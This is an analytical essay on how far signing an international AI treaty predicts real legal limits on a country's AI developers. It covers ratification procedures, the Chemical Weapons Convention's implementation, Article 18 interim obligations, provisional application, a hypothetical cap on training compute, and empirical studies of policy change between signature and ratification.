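# How Well a Signature on an AI Treaty Predicts Real Limits on a Country's AI Developers

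## The steps from a signature to a rule that binds a company

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Some states now use treaties to address artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation best known for its human rights court, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Signing comes early in a legal procedure that often takes years, and the companies that build AI systems are never parties to the treaty. How well a signature predicts future limits on those companies depends on what the government does afterwards.

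### From negotiation to enforcement

Officials negotiate a text, and the negotiating states then adopt it. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the formal act that establishes "the form and content of a treaty". After adoption, every state is still free not to join.

The treaty then opens for signature, which can take two forms. The usual form for a multilateral treaty (one among many states) is a signature subject to ratification. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, this signature authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue, but does not establish consent to the treaty's obligations. It does create the interim obligation, a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. The other form, a definitive signature, binds the state with no further step. Governments use it when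 a treaty does not call for ratification, according to *Definitive signature* on the UN treaty portal InforMEA. The founding agreements of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank work this way, according to *Committed to Rights*, a study of human rights treaties. A treaty's text states which kind of signature it allows, usually in the closing articles.

Ratification is the later act by which a state takes on the obligations. The government deposits a document with the treaty's depositary, the official who keeps the original and records who has joined. Approval at home usually comes first, and the time between signature and ratification varies widely. Fiji signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opens civilian chemical plants to inspection, on 14 January 1993 and deposited its ratification six days later. Myanmar signed on the same day but ratified in July 2015, according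 to *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018), a list from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty's inspections. Israel signed in 1993 but had still not ratified by the date of that list, so it was not a party. A state that never signed can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, as Syria did in 2013.

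A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force. Its text sets the conditions for this, typically a number of ratifications and a waiting period. Each state's legislature or a ministry then writes the implementing law, a statute or regulation that turns the state's duty into a duty on companies and people, and an agency or court has to enforce it.

### Why the duty stops at the state

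The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, defines a treaty as an agreement "concluded between States". A company cannot sign or ratify one, and ordinarily cannot breach one. The exceptions are mostly in human rights and criminal law, where international rules came to apply to individuals during the twentieth century. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for the US Congress, explains that international law generally leaves each state to decide how to carry out its promises at home. If the state does nothing, other states can complain, but the company's legal position does not change. In 1884 the US Supreme Court held that a treaty depends for its enforcement on "the interest and the honor of the governments which are parties to it".

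The last step is a constraint on developers, meaning an enforceable requirement that makes a company building AI do something it would not otherwise have done. A voluntary safety pledge ordinarily does not qualify, because no regulator can punish a company for dropping it. A law that requires developers to publish documents they all publish already does not qualify either, however heavy the fines, at least until one of them wants to stop. A country may also constrain its developers without any treaty, in which case signing one later adds nothing to the existing law.

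### The forms an American commitment can take

Several of the leading AI developers are American, and the United States has more than one way of making an international promise. American lawyers use the word "treaty" only for agreements that go through the Senate, while international lawyers use it for any binding agreement between states. Mulligan distinguishes these main forms:

| Form | Who approves it | Binding in international law? | Example |
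|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | Yes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president, with ordinary legislation through both houses of Congress | Yes | NAFTA, the 1990s trade pact with Canada and Mexico |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone, under constitutional powers | Yes | The 1973 Vietnam Peace Agreement |
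| Political commitment | The executive branch alone | No | The 1975 Helsinki Accords on European security and human rights |

Presidents also make executive agreements under the authority of earlier treaties. Mulligan cites estimates that executive agreements of all kinds make up more than 90% of US international agreements, so few go to the Senate as treaties.

The executive branch largely decides what legal form an agreement takes. The State Department weighs eight factors, including past practice, the preference of Congress and whether the agreement can take effect without new legislation. No court has settled which agreements must go to the Senate. When opponents of NAFTA challenged its form, a federal appeals court held that the question was political and declined to decide it. The Senate has pushed back hardest on arms control, declaring that it will consider agreements limiting American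 forces "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. On that precedent, a pact limiting military AI would probably need 67 votes in a full Senate, while a pact about commercial models might not.

Even a ratified treaty may create no rule that an American court can apply. A provision is self-executing if it has the force of domestic law on its own, and non-self-executing if Congress must legislate first. Lower courts have held or suggested that provisions that spend money, raise revenue or create crimes are non-self-executing. A requirement that AI companies hold licences or face prosecution would almost certainly be treated the same way. Until Congress acted, existing law would continue to govern the companies, and the United States could be in breach of the treaty. No court has settled whether Congress has a duty to pass the legislation. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1796 that the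 House of Representatives had to fund a treaty with Britain, and James Madison disagreed.

A president can join an agreement without going through Congress if existing statutes allow the executive to carry it out. The Obama administration defended its authority to join an anti-counterfeiting agreement partly on this ground, and made similar arguments for the Paris Agreement on climate change. Such agreements are quick to join but give the president little new domestic power.

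In Britain, the government signs and ratifies treaties, but a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it, but its approval is not required. Ministers usually have a majority, so they can pass the implementing law before ratifying. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 before the government deposited its ratification on 13 May of that year.

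The European Union can join treaties in its own right. The Council, which represents the member governments, authorises the signature and later concludes the agreement, often only with the European Parliament's consent. The agreement then binds the EU's institutions and its member states. If a treaty also covers matters outside the EU's powers, the member states usually have to ratify it too.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States

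The chemical weapons treaty went through every stage in the United States, and its civilian rules resemble what an AI treaty might require. Private firms report on an activity that is nearly always harmless and let inspectors in to check.

Talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention began under Ronald Reagan, according to Bill Clinton's *Statement on the Senate Decision* (1997). The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, adopted the text on 3 September 1992, and the United States signed it in Paris on 13 January 1993, a week before George H. W. Bush left office. Clinton's administration then sent the treaty to the Senate. The convention was to enter into force 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification. Hungary deposited that ratification on 31 October 1996, which set a deadline of 29 April 1997. The Senate gave its consent on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it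 needed. The United States deposited its ratification the next day, four years and three months after signing.

The Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent, which Clinton accepted in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Under established practice, a president who rejects such conditions cannot ratify the treaty. Negotiations before the vote had led to a requirement that the government get a warrant before any involuntary search of an American business, so senators were shaping the rule for companies before it was written.

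Ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention bound the United States but did not by itself bind its chemical companies. The country's first declarations on industry were due by July 1997. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*, Clinton signed the implementing act only in October 1998, a June 1999 executive order directed agencies to write the rules, and the Commerce Department issued its regulations on 30 December 1999. The association, a Washington research and advocacy group, blames disputes between agencies for the delay and says the United States was in "technical" non-compliance for more than two years.

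The OPCW moved some of the American inspections it had planned for 1999 to other countries, whose governments resented the change. By May 2000 it had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections outside the United States, some at foreign subsidiaries of American companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), a Commerce Department release. So for three years inspectors could visit an American company's plants abroad but not its plants in the United States.

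The declarations were submitted in March 2000 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), but in April according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical and biological weapon*. The dates probably differ because companies had until 30 March to report to the Commerce Department, and the State Department then passed the files on. The first inspection of a commercial plant took place in May 2000, seven years and four months after the signature. The Bureau's *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008) confirms the inspection date.

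The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* extends the duty to companies by defining "person" to include corporations. Any person who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a chemical weapon faces prison, and firms that handle the listed chemicals must keep records and submit reports. An owner may refuse inspectors "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then seek a warrant from a judge. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection carries a penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation.

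Congress also limited inspections under the convention. The president may refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that supporters of the convention called these provisions "treaty-breaking", partly because other countries might copy them.

The ban itself probably changed little for companies, which had no wish to make nerve gas, and Washington had already decided to destroy its own stockpile. The reporting and inspection duties did change behaviour, so they were a real constraint in the sense defined above, though a light one. By February 2006, more than 640 American plant sites had to file declarations and the Bureau of Industry and Security had hosted 67 inspections. Companies reported an average cost of about $24,000 each, 55% below the forecast.

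Many other parties did not get that far. The convention's Article VII requires each of them to enact penal legislation, a duty that Goldman (2002), a Commerce Department official, called paramount. Nearly nine years after the convention took effect, 86% of the parties had set up the required national office, but only 35% had adopted the full set of laws and administrative measures. The 35% figure gives a country with no chemical industry the same weight as Germany, so it probably overstates how much of the world's industry escaped regulation.

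### Links to watch in an AI treaty

- Does the treaty call for ratification, or does the signature bind the state by itself?
- What may a government still do, or allow its companies to do, after signing and before ratifying?
- Whose approval does ratification need at home, and are the votes there?
- How many ratifications must the treaty collect before it enters into force?
- Will the government that signed still be in office when the next step falls due, and can its successor back out?
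- Do the obligations cover private developers, or only what public bodies do with AI?
- Does carrying them out require a new statute, and what exceptions will the legislature write into it?
- Which agency will check on the companies, and what can it do to one that refuses?
- Would the companies have behaved the same way without the treaty?

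## What international law requires of a state that has signed but not ratified

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties places an interim obligation on a signatory to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty". This requires much less than obeying the treaty. *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (Rydberg, 2024) reports that no court or tribunal has ever held that a state violated Article 18 itself. How much the obligation would restrain a government with AI companies on its territory depends mostly on the meaning of "defeat", which the Vienna Convention does not define.

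### The two situations Article 18 covers

Paragraph (a) applies to a state that has signed subject to ratification, or to acceptance or approval, which are other names for the same step. The duty lasts until the state has "made its intention clear not to become a party". It has no time limit and continues even after the treaty enters into force among other states. By 2018, for example, Israel had owed this duty under the Chemical Weapons Convention for 25 years.

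Article 18 does not say how a signatory must end its duty not to defeat the treaty. At the first Vienna conference, the French delegation argued that the most obvious way for a state to show that it did not intend to join was to defeat the treaty. Critics replied that Article 18 would forbid nothing on that reading. Rydberg concludes that a state must announce its intention publicly and with some formality, preferably in a note to the depositary, and that the duty ends on the day it deposits the note. Signatories can therefore leave faster than full parties, which usually have to give notice and wait. Swaine (2003), in *Unsigning*, calls this the "exit gap" and argues that even an effective interim obligation would not hold a treaty together while the gap remained.

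Paragraph (b) applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed". Neither the Convention nor any court has fixed how long is too long. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took 12 years to enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, was still not in force 28 years later, and Rydberg doubts that it ever will be. A state that ratified the test ban in the 1990s has a fair argument that its duty has lapsed, but a state that only signed cannot make that argument and owes the duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, suggested a fixed period, such as three years, after which a signature would lapse. An AI treaty that needed ratification by both the United States and China could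 easily be delayed as the test ban has been.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only "acts", so a signatory that leaves its laws as they are does not breach it. Signatories also have no duty to ratify. Swaine notes that some of the drafters wanted to oblige signatories at least to submit the treaty to the national body that decides on ratification, but the Convention does not require this.

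### Drafting history and standing as custom

When most treaties were agreements between monarchs, an authorised envoy's signature bound the monarch, and ratification only confirmed that the envoy had acted with authority. Bradley traces the modern separation of signature from ratification to the American and French revolutions, when both countries began to reserve the right to ratify in the powers they gave their negotiators. In 1819 the US Secretary of State, John Quincy Adams, had to explain to the Spanish minister that the American constitution never allowed a negotiator unlimited powers. European governments eventually stopped protesting, and as unratified treaties became common, lawyers had to work out what legal effect a signature alone still had.

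Under a model code of treaty law that a Harvard research project drew up in 1935, a signatory had no duty to perform the treaty, but good faith sometimes required it to avoid acts that would make performance "impossible or more difficult". For example, a state that had agreed to demilitarise a border zone should not increase its armaments there while ratification was pending.

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Vienna Convention, was unconvinced at first. J. L. Brierly, its first rapporteur on treaties, considered the duty moral rather than legal and found the material supporting it "too fragmentary and inconclusive" to codify. His successor, Hersch Lauterpacht, considered it legal but narrow, prohibiting bad-faith acts meant to deprive the other party of the benefits it had bargained for. His example was a state that agrees to cede territory and then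 disposes of the public property that would have passed to the new owner.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) extended the duty not to frustrate a treaty's object to states that were still negotiating. The Vienna conference dropped that extension and replaced "frustrate" with "defeat". *The Obligation of a State not to Frustrate the Object* (Morvay, 1967), a commentary on the draft, treated the duty as an exception to the rule that a treaty has effects only once it is in force. Roberto Ago, the Commission's Italian member, recalled in 1965 that it had been thinking mainly of agreements between two states. One state can easily defeat the purpose of a bilateral treaty alone, but it would find that harder with an AI treaty of forty members, unless it was one of the few countries where most frontier models are trained.

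As a treaty, the Vienna Convention binds only its parties. France and India have never joined it, and the United States has signed but not ratified. Article 18 applies to these countries only if it is also customary international law, meaning a rule that states generally follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Rydberg treats it as custom. Bradley found more doubt and cites several standard textbooks that call the point uncertain or controversial. Much of the disagreement is probably about how broad the duty is. The evidence for a narrow duty not to deliberately undermine a treaty is much stronger than the evidence for a duty to comply with its main terms.

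The United States signed the Vienna Convention on 24 April 1970, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, and the Nixon administration asked for the Senate's consent in 1971. The State Department told the Senate that the Article 18 rule was "widely recognized in customary international law", and Secretary of State Colin Powell reaffirmed that view in 2001. The executive branch therefore accepts the interim obligation, although the Senate has never consented to the convention. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee objected to a different provision, Article 46, which it feared would let presidents bind the country without a two-thirds vote, and the State Department rejected the committee's proposed fix.

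Bradley sees a constitutional problem with a broad interim obligation. A president signs a treaty alone, so the obligation would let one person commit the country to things that need the Senate's consent. Michael Glennon, another American legal scholar, argued in 1990 that a president may treat the signature as authority to avoid defeating the treaty. Bradley doubts that international custom can enlarge a president's powers at home, and his position fits better with the requirement of Senate consent. If he is right, signing an AI treaty would give a president no new legal power over AI companies.

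### What counts as defeating a treaty

A treaty's "object and purpose" is a vague idea. Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, counts seven uses of the phrase in the Vienna Convention, which never defines it. Courts usually look for it in the treaty's title, preamble and opening articles. It is harder to decide when a state's conduct defeats that purpose, and legal scholars have proposed several tests.

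Bradley reads Article 18 narrowly, as forbidding only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or to benefit from it, after ratification. The standard example is a state that signs a treaty requiring it to return certain objects, then destroys them before ratifying. On this reading, Article 18 allows conduct that a state can reverse. Some commentators argued that the United States breached Article 18 by executing people for crimes committed as juveniles, because it had signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which forbids this. Bradley answered that the country could stop the executions once it had ratified.

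The Harvard phrase "more difficult" sets a stricter standard, since a state can make later compliance harder without making it impossible. Anthony Aust, who wrote a standard textbook on treaties, took a similar position, that a signatory must do nothing that would affect its ability to comply fully once the treaty is in force.

Lauterpacht's version depends on bad faith, which is difficult to prove because governments seldom publish their real motives. Klabbers, in *How to Defeat a Treaty's Object and Purpose Pending Entry into Force*, rejects all the existing tests as inadequate and proposes one of "manifest intent", under which an outside observer would judge whether the conduct itself shows an intention to undermine the treaty. Klabbers considers this test more objective, and better suited to treaties that set general norms than to those that exchange specific benefits. It still leaves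 room for argument, because a government can usually find a respectable reason for what it did.

Under the broadest reading, a signatory breaches its obligation if it violates a core provision of the treaty. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, two scholars of human rights treaties, argued in 2003 that a treaty's core obligations bind a state once it signs, and the Clinton administration took a similar view of the nuclear test ban. This reading is appealing for weapons treaties because a state that arms itself before the treaty takes effect may create the danger that the treaty addresses. Rydberg quotes another lawyer, Michie, who argued that signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to observe most of its basic prohibitions, including the ban on producing the weapons, before it entered into force.

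Klabbers objects that if breaking a provision defeats the treaty, then the treaty in effect takes legal force on signature and ratification adds nothing. Bradley adds that a broad duty would make governments slower to sign and quicker to cancel. Rydberg's middle position is that breaking a core provision may be serious enough to defeat the treaty but does not do so automatically. Rydberg relies on Palchetti's chapter *Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention* (2011) for how high that threshold is. The Convention's text favours the narrower tests, because the drafters chose the verb "defeat" and included a separate article for states that want to apply a treaty early.

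These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same conduct. While still a signatory of the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the United States began seeking agreements in which other countries promised not to hand Americans over to the court. Rydberg considers this a breach of Article 18. Bradley says only that such agreements would arguably deprive other parties of the treaty's benefits. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and *Why China Should Unsign*, a law review article, argues that China does not meet even a signatory's minimal duty. As a remedy, it proposes that other governments confront China and that China give up its signature.

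### What courts have done with the duty

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled on a related question in 1926. Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919. That December, before the treaty took effect, it transferred a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, to a private company. The court held that Germany could dispose of its property until sovereignty over the region passed to Poland. Only a misuse of that right could breach the treaty, and the complaining state had to prove misuse.

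Turkey signed the Treaty of Lausanne in July 1923. Before the treaty entered into force a year later, Turkish authorities seized the contents of a Greek national's safe deposit box. In *Megalidis v. Turkey* (1928), a mixed Greek and Turkish arbitral tribunal held the seizure unlawful because, from the moment of signature, the parties could not do anything that might impair the operation of the treaty's clauses. The decision is the best judicial support for a strong obligation between signature and entry into force, but it predates the Vienna Convention by four decades, and the treaty was already in force when the tribunal ruled.

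Rydberg calls *Opel Austria v. Council* perhaps the most relevant modern case. In December 1993 the Council of the European Union imposed a 4.9% duty on gearboxes that General Motors made in Austria. A week earlier the European Communities had approved the European Economic Area agreement, which banned such duties from 1 January 1994. In 1997 the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the duty, reasoning that once the Communities had deposited their approval and the starting date was known, traders could legitimately expect no new measures that contradicted the agreement. The judges drew on Article 18 as an expression of good faith, but they annulled the duty under EU law's own protection of legitimate expectations.

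*Opel Austria* is therefore weak evidence of how the law treats states that have only signed. The Communities had already ratified, so paragraph (b) applied, and the agreement was days away from taking effect. The company could also challenge the measure in a court with the power to strike it down. A signatory to an AI treaty might be years from ratifying it, and most other legal systems do not let a company or a citizen challenge national policy based on a treaty that is not in force.

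Governments invoke Article 18 more readily than courts apply it. In 2010 the European Parliament asked for a two-week pause in an agreement that gave the United States access to European financial messaging data. The two sides were already applying the agreement, although the Parliament had not yet voted on it. The Council replied that it could not suspend the agreement because it had signed it. Rydberg finds this doubtful, because by that reasoning a state that starts applying a treaty before it enters into force could never stop without defeating the treaty's object and purpose.

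### Provisional application and the Yukos awards

States that want more than the interim obligation can agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, which Article 25 of the Vienna Convention calls provisional application. They can write this into the treaty or agree on it separately. The provisions they choose are then legally binding, and a state that breaks them incurs international responsibility. A state can usually end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

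Provisional application allows negotiators to put the most urgent rule into effect first. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a state may declare, on signing or ratifying, that it will provisionally apply the two articles that restrict arms exports. The convention banning anti-personnel mines allows the same for its central prohibition, but only from ratification. National parliaments sometimes limit the practice. Swiss law ends provisional application if the government fails to submit the treaty to parliament within six months.

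The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, shows how much difference provisional application can make. Russia signed the treaty on 17 December 1994 but never ratified it. However, Article 45 committed signatories to apply the treaty provisionally to the extent that this was not inconsistent with their constitution, laws or regulations. In the 2000s the Russian state broke up Yukos, then one of the country's largest oil companies, through tax demands and forced sales. The majority shareholders brought claims under the treaty to an arbitral tribunal in The Hague.

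Russia argued that it had never agreed to arbitrate, but the tribunal disagreed in its interim awards of 30 November 2009. It held that the test under Article 45 was whether Russian law allowed provisional application in general, which it did, and that the whole treaty had therefore applied, including the arbitration clause. Russia's provisional application had ended on 19 October 2009, after it gave notice, but the treaty continued to protect earlier investments for another 20 years. In 2014 the tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion.

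The main question was whether a government can accept arbitration by signature alone when its own law may require parliament's approval. A Dutch district court set the awards aside in 2016 because it found the arbitration clause inconsistent with Russian law. An appeal court restored them in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. Russia has refused to pay, and the former shareholders have pursued its assets abroad.

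The shareholders won because a clause in the treaty put detailed obligations into effect before ratification, including an obligation to accept arbitration. Most treaties subject to ratification have no such clause, and Article 18 could not have produced the same result.

### A treaty that caps training compute

Suppose forty states sign a treaty that forbids any AI training run of more than 10^28 arithmetic operations and obliges each party to enforce this training compute limit in its territory. One signatory has not yet ratified the treaty.

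If a private company in that country trains a larger model, the signatory has almost certainly not breached Article 18. A state generally answers for a company's conduct only in limited circumstances, such as when the government directs the work. The government's failure to stop the training is an omission, but the article covers acts. This is the most likely case, since private companies train most of the largest models.

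A run by a government laboratory is an act of the state, and so is a statute that bars regulators from limiting compute. How the two would fare depends on the meaning of "defeat":

| Reading of "defeat" | A government laboratory trains a model above the cap | The legislature bars regulators from limiting training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Makes later compliance impossible | No breach in most cases, because the laboratory can stop | No breach, because the legislature can repeal the law |
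| Makes later compliance harder | Probably no breach | Arguable breach |
| Shows a manifest intent to undermine the treaty | Depends on the timing and on other explanations | Depends on what officials said the law was for |
| Violates a core provision | Breach | Probably a breach, since the treaty requires enforcement |

The result for the training run could depend on the treaty's design. If the treaty required each country to cut its compute by a percentage from its level at entry into force, a signatory could raise its own allowance by training more beforehand. Bradley discusses a close parallel, in which a state secretly and substantially builds up its weapons before a treaty requires percentage cuts, and considers it a possible but uncertain breach. A signatory could not raise its allowance this way under a fixed cap, which is closer to SALT II, the unratified 1979 US-Soviet agreement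 that set numerical limits on nuclear forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), both signatories were bound by the interim obligation under SALT II.

It also matters whether the laboratory publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The laboratory can delete a model it has kept to itself, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and ratifying the treaty later will not get them back. If the treaty's purpose was to stop such powerful models from spreading, publishing the weights would resemble destroying the objects in Bradley's example, and might be a violation even under the narrow test.

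The statute is harder to judge. Bradley argues that a state can repeal a bad law when it ratifies a human rights treaty, and the same is true here. But a repeal needs votes, and in the United States it would need either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Under the Harvard standard, that obstacle counts. A promise to compensate AI companies for any future limit would be a stronger case than an ordinary statute, because the state would have to pay to comply. Openly passing the law to block the treaty would help prove manifest intent, but it would not by itself end the signature's legal effect, because in the American system the executive branch announces whether the country intends to join.

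Even a clear breach would probably have few legal consequences. The treaty's own penalties and dispute procedures would not yet apply, and other states could sue only in a court whose jurisdiction the signatory had accepted. They could protest, delay their own ratifications or start larger training runs themselves.

A clause on provisional application, modelled on the one in the Arms Trade Treaty, would let each government declare on signing that it was already applying the cap. This would give other signatories a specific rule to rely on. The U.S. State Department's position is that provisional application must stay "within the President's competence under U.S. law". A president could probably use such a declaration to limit training at federal laboratories, but it would not constrain private developers unless an existing statute covered them.

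## Whether states change their policies between signature and ratification

Article 18 does not require a signatory to change its laws, but some governments do so anyway. Political scientists have found policy changes between signature and ratification, for example in women's rights and car emission standards. It is harder to show that signing caused these changes, because governments tend to sign treaties they already agree with. Most statistical studies of treaties also measure only what happens after ratification, so they miss anything a government did earlier in response to the treaty.

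### Women's rights after signing CEDAW

The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) opened for signature in March 1980. Almost eighty states signed at once, and most signatories ratified within five years. Twenty-one took longer. Afghanistan took 23 years, and the United States, which signed in 1980, had not ratified more than four decades later. Between 1980 and 2010, there were 406 country-years (one country observed for one year) in which a state had signed but not ratified. The United States and Afghanistan account for more than fifty of them.

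Audrey Comstock's *Committed to Rights* uses these country-years to test whether signing alone is associated with better treatment of women. The data cover at least 155 states, starting in 1970 in some models, and Comstock controlled for democracy, wealth, population and war. A simple comparison would still mislead, because a government that plans to improve women's rights is more likely to sign. Comstock therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a state signs but affect the outcome in no other way. Researchers can treat the part of signing that these factors explain as if chance had assigned it.

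Her instruments were a common law legal tradition and the number of countries in the region that had committed to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). Some models added a third, the difficulty of ratifying a treaty under the country's own rules. The results depend on which measure of women's rights she used:

| Measure | Scale | Difference associated with signing |
|---|---|---|
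| World Bank index of women's legal and economic position | 0 to 100 | About 42 points higher |
| Women's economic rights | 0 to 3 | About 2 points higher |
| Women's political rights | 0 to 3 | Lower |
| Combined index of economic, political and social rights | 0 to 9 | Higher, but not statistically significant |
| Women's political empowerment, with the third instrument added | 0 to 1 | Higher |

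The 42-point gain is too large to take at face value. The World Bank index is built on 35 questions about women's access to jobs and legal rights, so a gain of 42 points would mean about fifteen answers changing in a country's favour, usually in less than five years. A country that started at the sample average of 59 would finish at 101, above the maximum of 100. The countries whose decision to sign depended on the instruments may have started lower, which would make the estimate less absurd but still implausible. The main gains are also significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. If signing did nothing, results this strong would still occur by chance up to one time in ten.

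The instruments are probably part of the problem. Common law countries inherited English rules on marriage, property and employment, and the World Bank index scores some of those subjects directly, so legal tradition may affect the score independently of CEDAW. Comstock used regional commitment to the ICCPR instead of CEDAW to make the instrument less closely related to women's rights, but Article 3 of the ICCPR requires equal civil and political rights for men and women. The regional count also only rises over time, and women's legal rights generally improved in the same decades, so both would rise together even if signatures had no effect. Comstock reports tests that support the instruments, but no test can prove that an instrument does not affect the outcome in other ways.

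Signing CEDAW was associated with lower scores on one measure of women's political rights and higher scores on another. Comstock attributes the lower scores to governments and activists concentrating on social and economic rights, which CEDAW covers more fully than earlier treaties did. Unstable estimates are at least as likely an explanation.

Another model, which compares each country with itself over time, is more credible. In it, neither signing nor civil society had a significant effect alone, but signing was associated with better scores where citizens also belonged to international non-governmental organisations. The gain was about one point on a seven-point scale in countries with one to 500 such memberships, and smaller in countries with thousands. The membership count includes organisations that have nothing to do with women, so it may reflect a country's openness as much as pressure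 from activists.

Individual cases show more clearly how people at home can use a signature. While Zimbabwe was only a signatory, its Supreme Court referred to CEDAW in two cases, on the age of marriage and on the distribution of marital property. American campaigners who could not get the treaty through the Senate turned to local government. San Francisco passed a CEDAW ordinance in 1998, and by 2019 nine cities had full ordinances and 32 cities or counties had passed resolutions. China was still only a signatory of the ICCPR when it sought a seat on the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. Amnesty International cited violations of the ICCPR among its reasons for objecting, but it is not clear that the pressure changed anything in China.

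In the chapter *Signature* of *Committed to Rights* (2021), Comstock tested both the ICCPR and CEDAW and found that signing predicted better human rights only in states where the legislature can block ratification. Comstock argues that a government facing a difficult legislature signs to show its support early, because signing is the step it can take alone. A government that can ratify by itself but only signs is probably less serious about the treaty.

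This finding probably doesn't apply well to AI developers, even though the legislature can block ratification in the United States. A president can order federal police and prisons to treat people better without Congress's approval, but usually needs its votes to restrict private companies.

### Trade partners and investors

Car emission standards are a closer match for AI because companies have to obey them. Baccini and Urpelainen (2013) found in *Before ratification* that developing countries adopted these standards after signing trade agreements with rich countries but before ratifying the agreements.

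Their explanation is that a trade agreement needs ratification on both sides, and a few domestic groups in the partner country may have the power to block it. A developing country that expects to gain from the agreement can win those groups over by adopting a policy that benefits them. Emission standards, for example, would benefit carmakers in rich countries because they already have the technology that the standards require. On this account, research that looks only at what happens after ratification underestimates the effects of treaties.

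Developing countries have other reasons to regulate car emissions. Thirty-six have adopted standards from richer countries with no international requirement to do so, and some would have acted whether or not they had a trade agreement to ratify. The timing is the best evidence for Baccini and Urpelainen's explanation, since a country that was only copying its neighbours would have no particular reason to act between signature and ratification. Clara Brandi and her co-authors studied environmental law more broadly and also found countries passing laws before treaties entered into force.

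Private investors seem to give a signature less weight. Under a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to protect each other's investors, usually with a right to take disputes to arbitration. Egger and Pfaffermayr (2004), in *The impact of bilateral investment treaties on foreign direct investment*, found that these treaties raised investment once the governments had implemented them. Signature alone had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant in most of their estimates. That makes sense if investors mainly value the right to arbitrate, because they cannot normally use it until the treaty is in force. The Yukos shareholders could use it without Russia's ratification only because the Energy Charter Treaty had a clause on provisional application.

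### The selection effect

A signatory may behave well because it signed, or it may have signed because it already meant to behave that way. If many states sign for the second reason, signatories will behave better than other states even when a treaty has no effect. Researchers have debated this selection effect most closely for Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

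An IMF member that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as a company's payments to foreign suppliers. Political scientists usually call this "signing", but the obligation binds a government as soon as it informs the Fund that it accepts, so acceptance is closer to ratification than to a signature that still needs ratifying. What governments did in the years before accepting is therefore the closest parallel to what states do between signing and ratifying an ordinary treaty.

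Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that IMF members that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than similar members that had not. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed the same data, which cover up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. In the raw data, members that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for members that had not.

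Countries made much of the change before they committed. About four years before countries accepted the IMF's Article VIII, the share of them with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Over those four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already accepted. The IMF's practice of encouraging members to remove most or all of their restrictions before accepting helps explain this.

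Simmons had controlled for measurable differences between countries, but some differences are hard to measure, such as how strongly a government favors open markets. A government that strongly favors them is more likely both to accept Article VIII and to leave payments unrestricted. To allow for this, von Stein used a model that estimates the two decisions together and lets unmeasured factors influence both. The estimated effect fell to 13 points, and she concluded that the legal commitment did little by itself to constrain governments.

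Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that are already willing to comply and still constrain them. A government may intend to comply when it accepts, and then face a currency crisis that makes restrictions tempting. Because it has staked its reputation on the commitment, it will try harder to avoid them than a government that promised nothing. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that if a government removes its restrictions in preparation for accepting Article VIII, the treaty has already influenced it.

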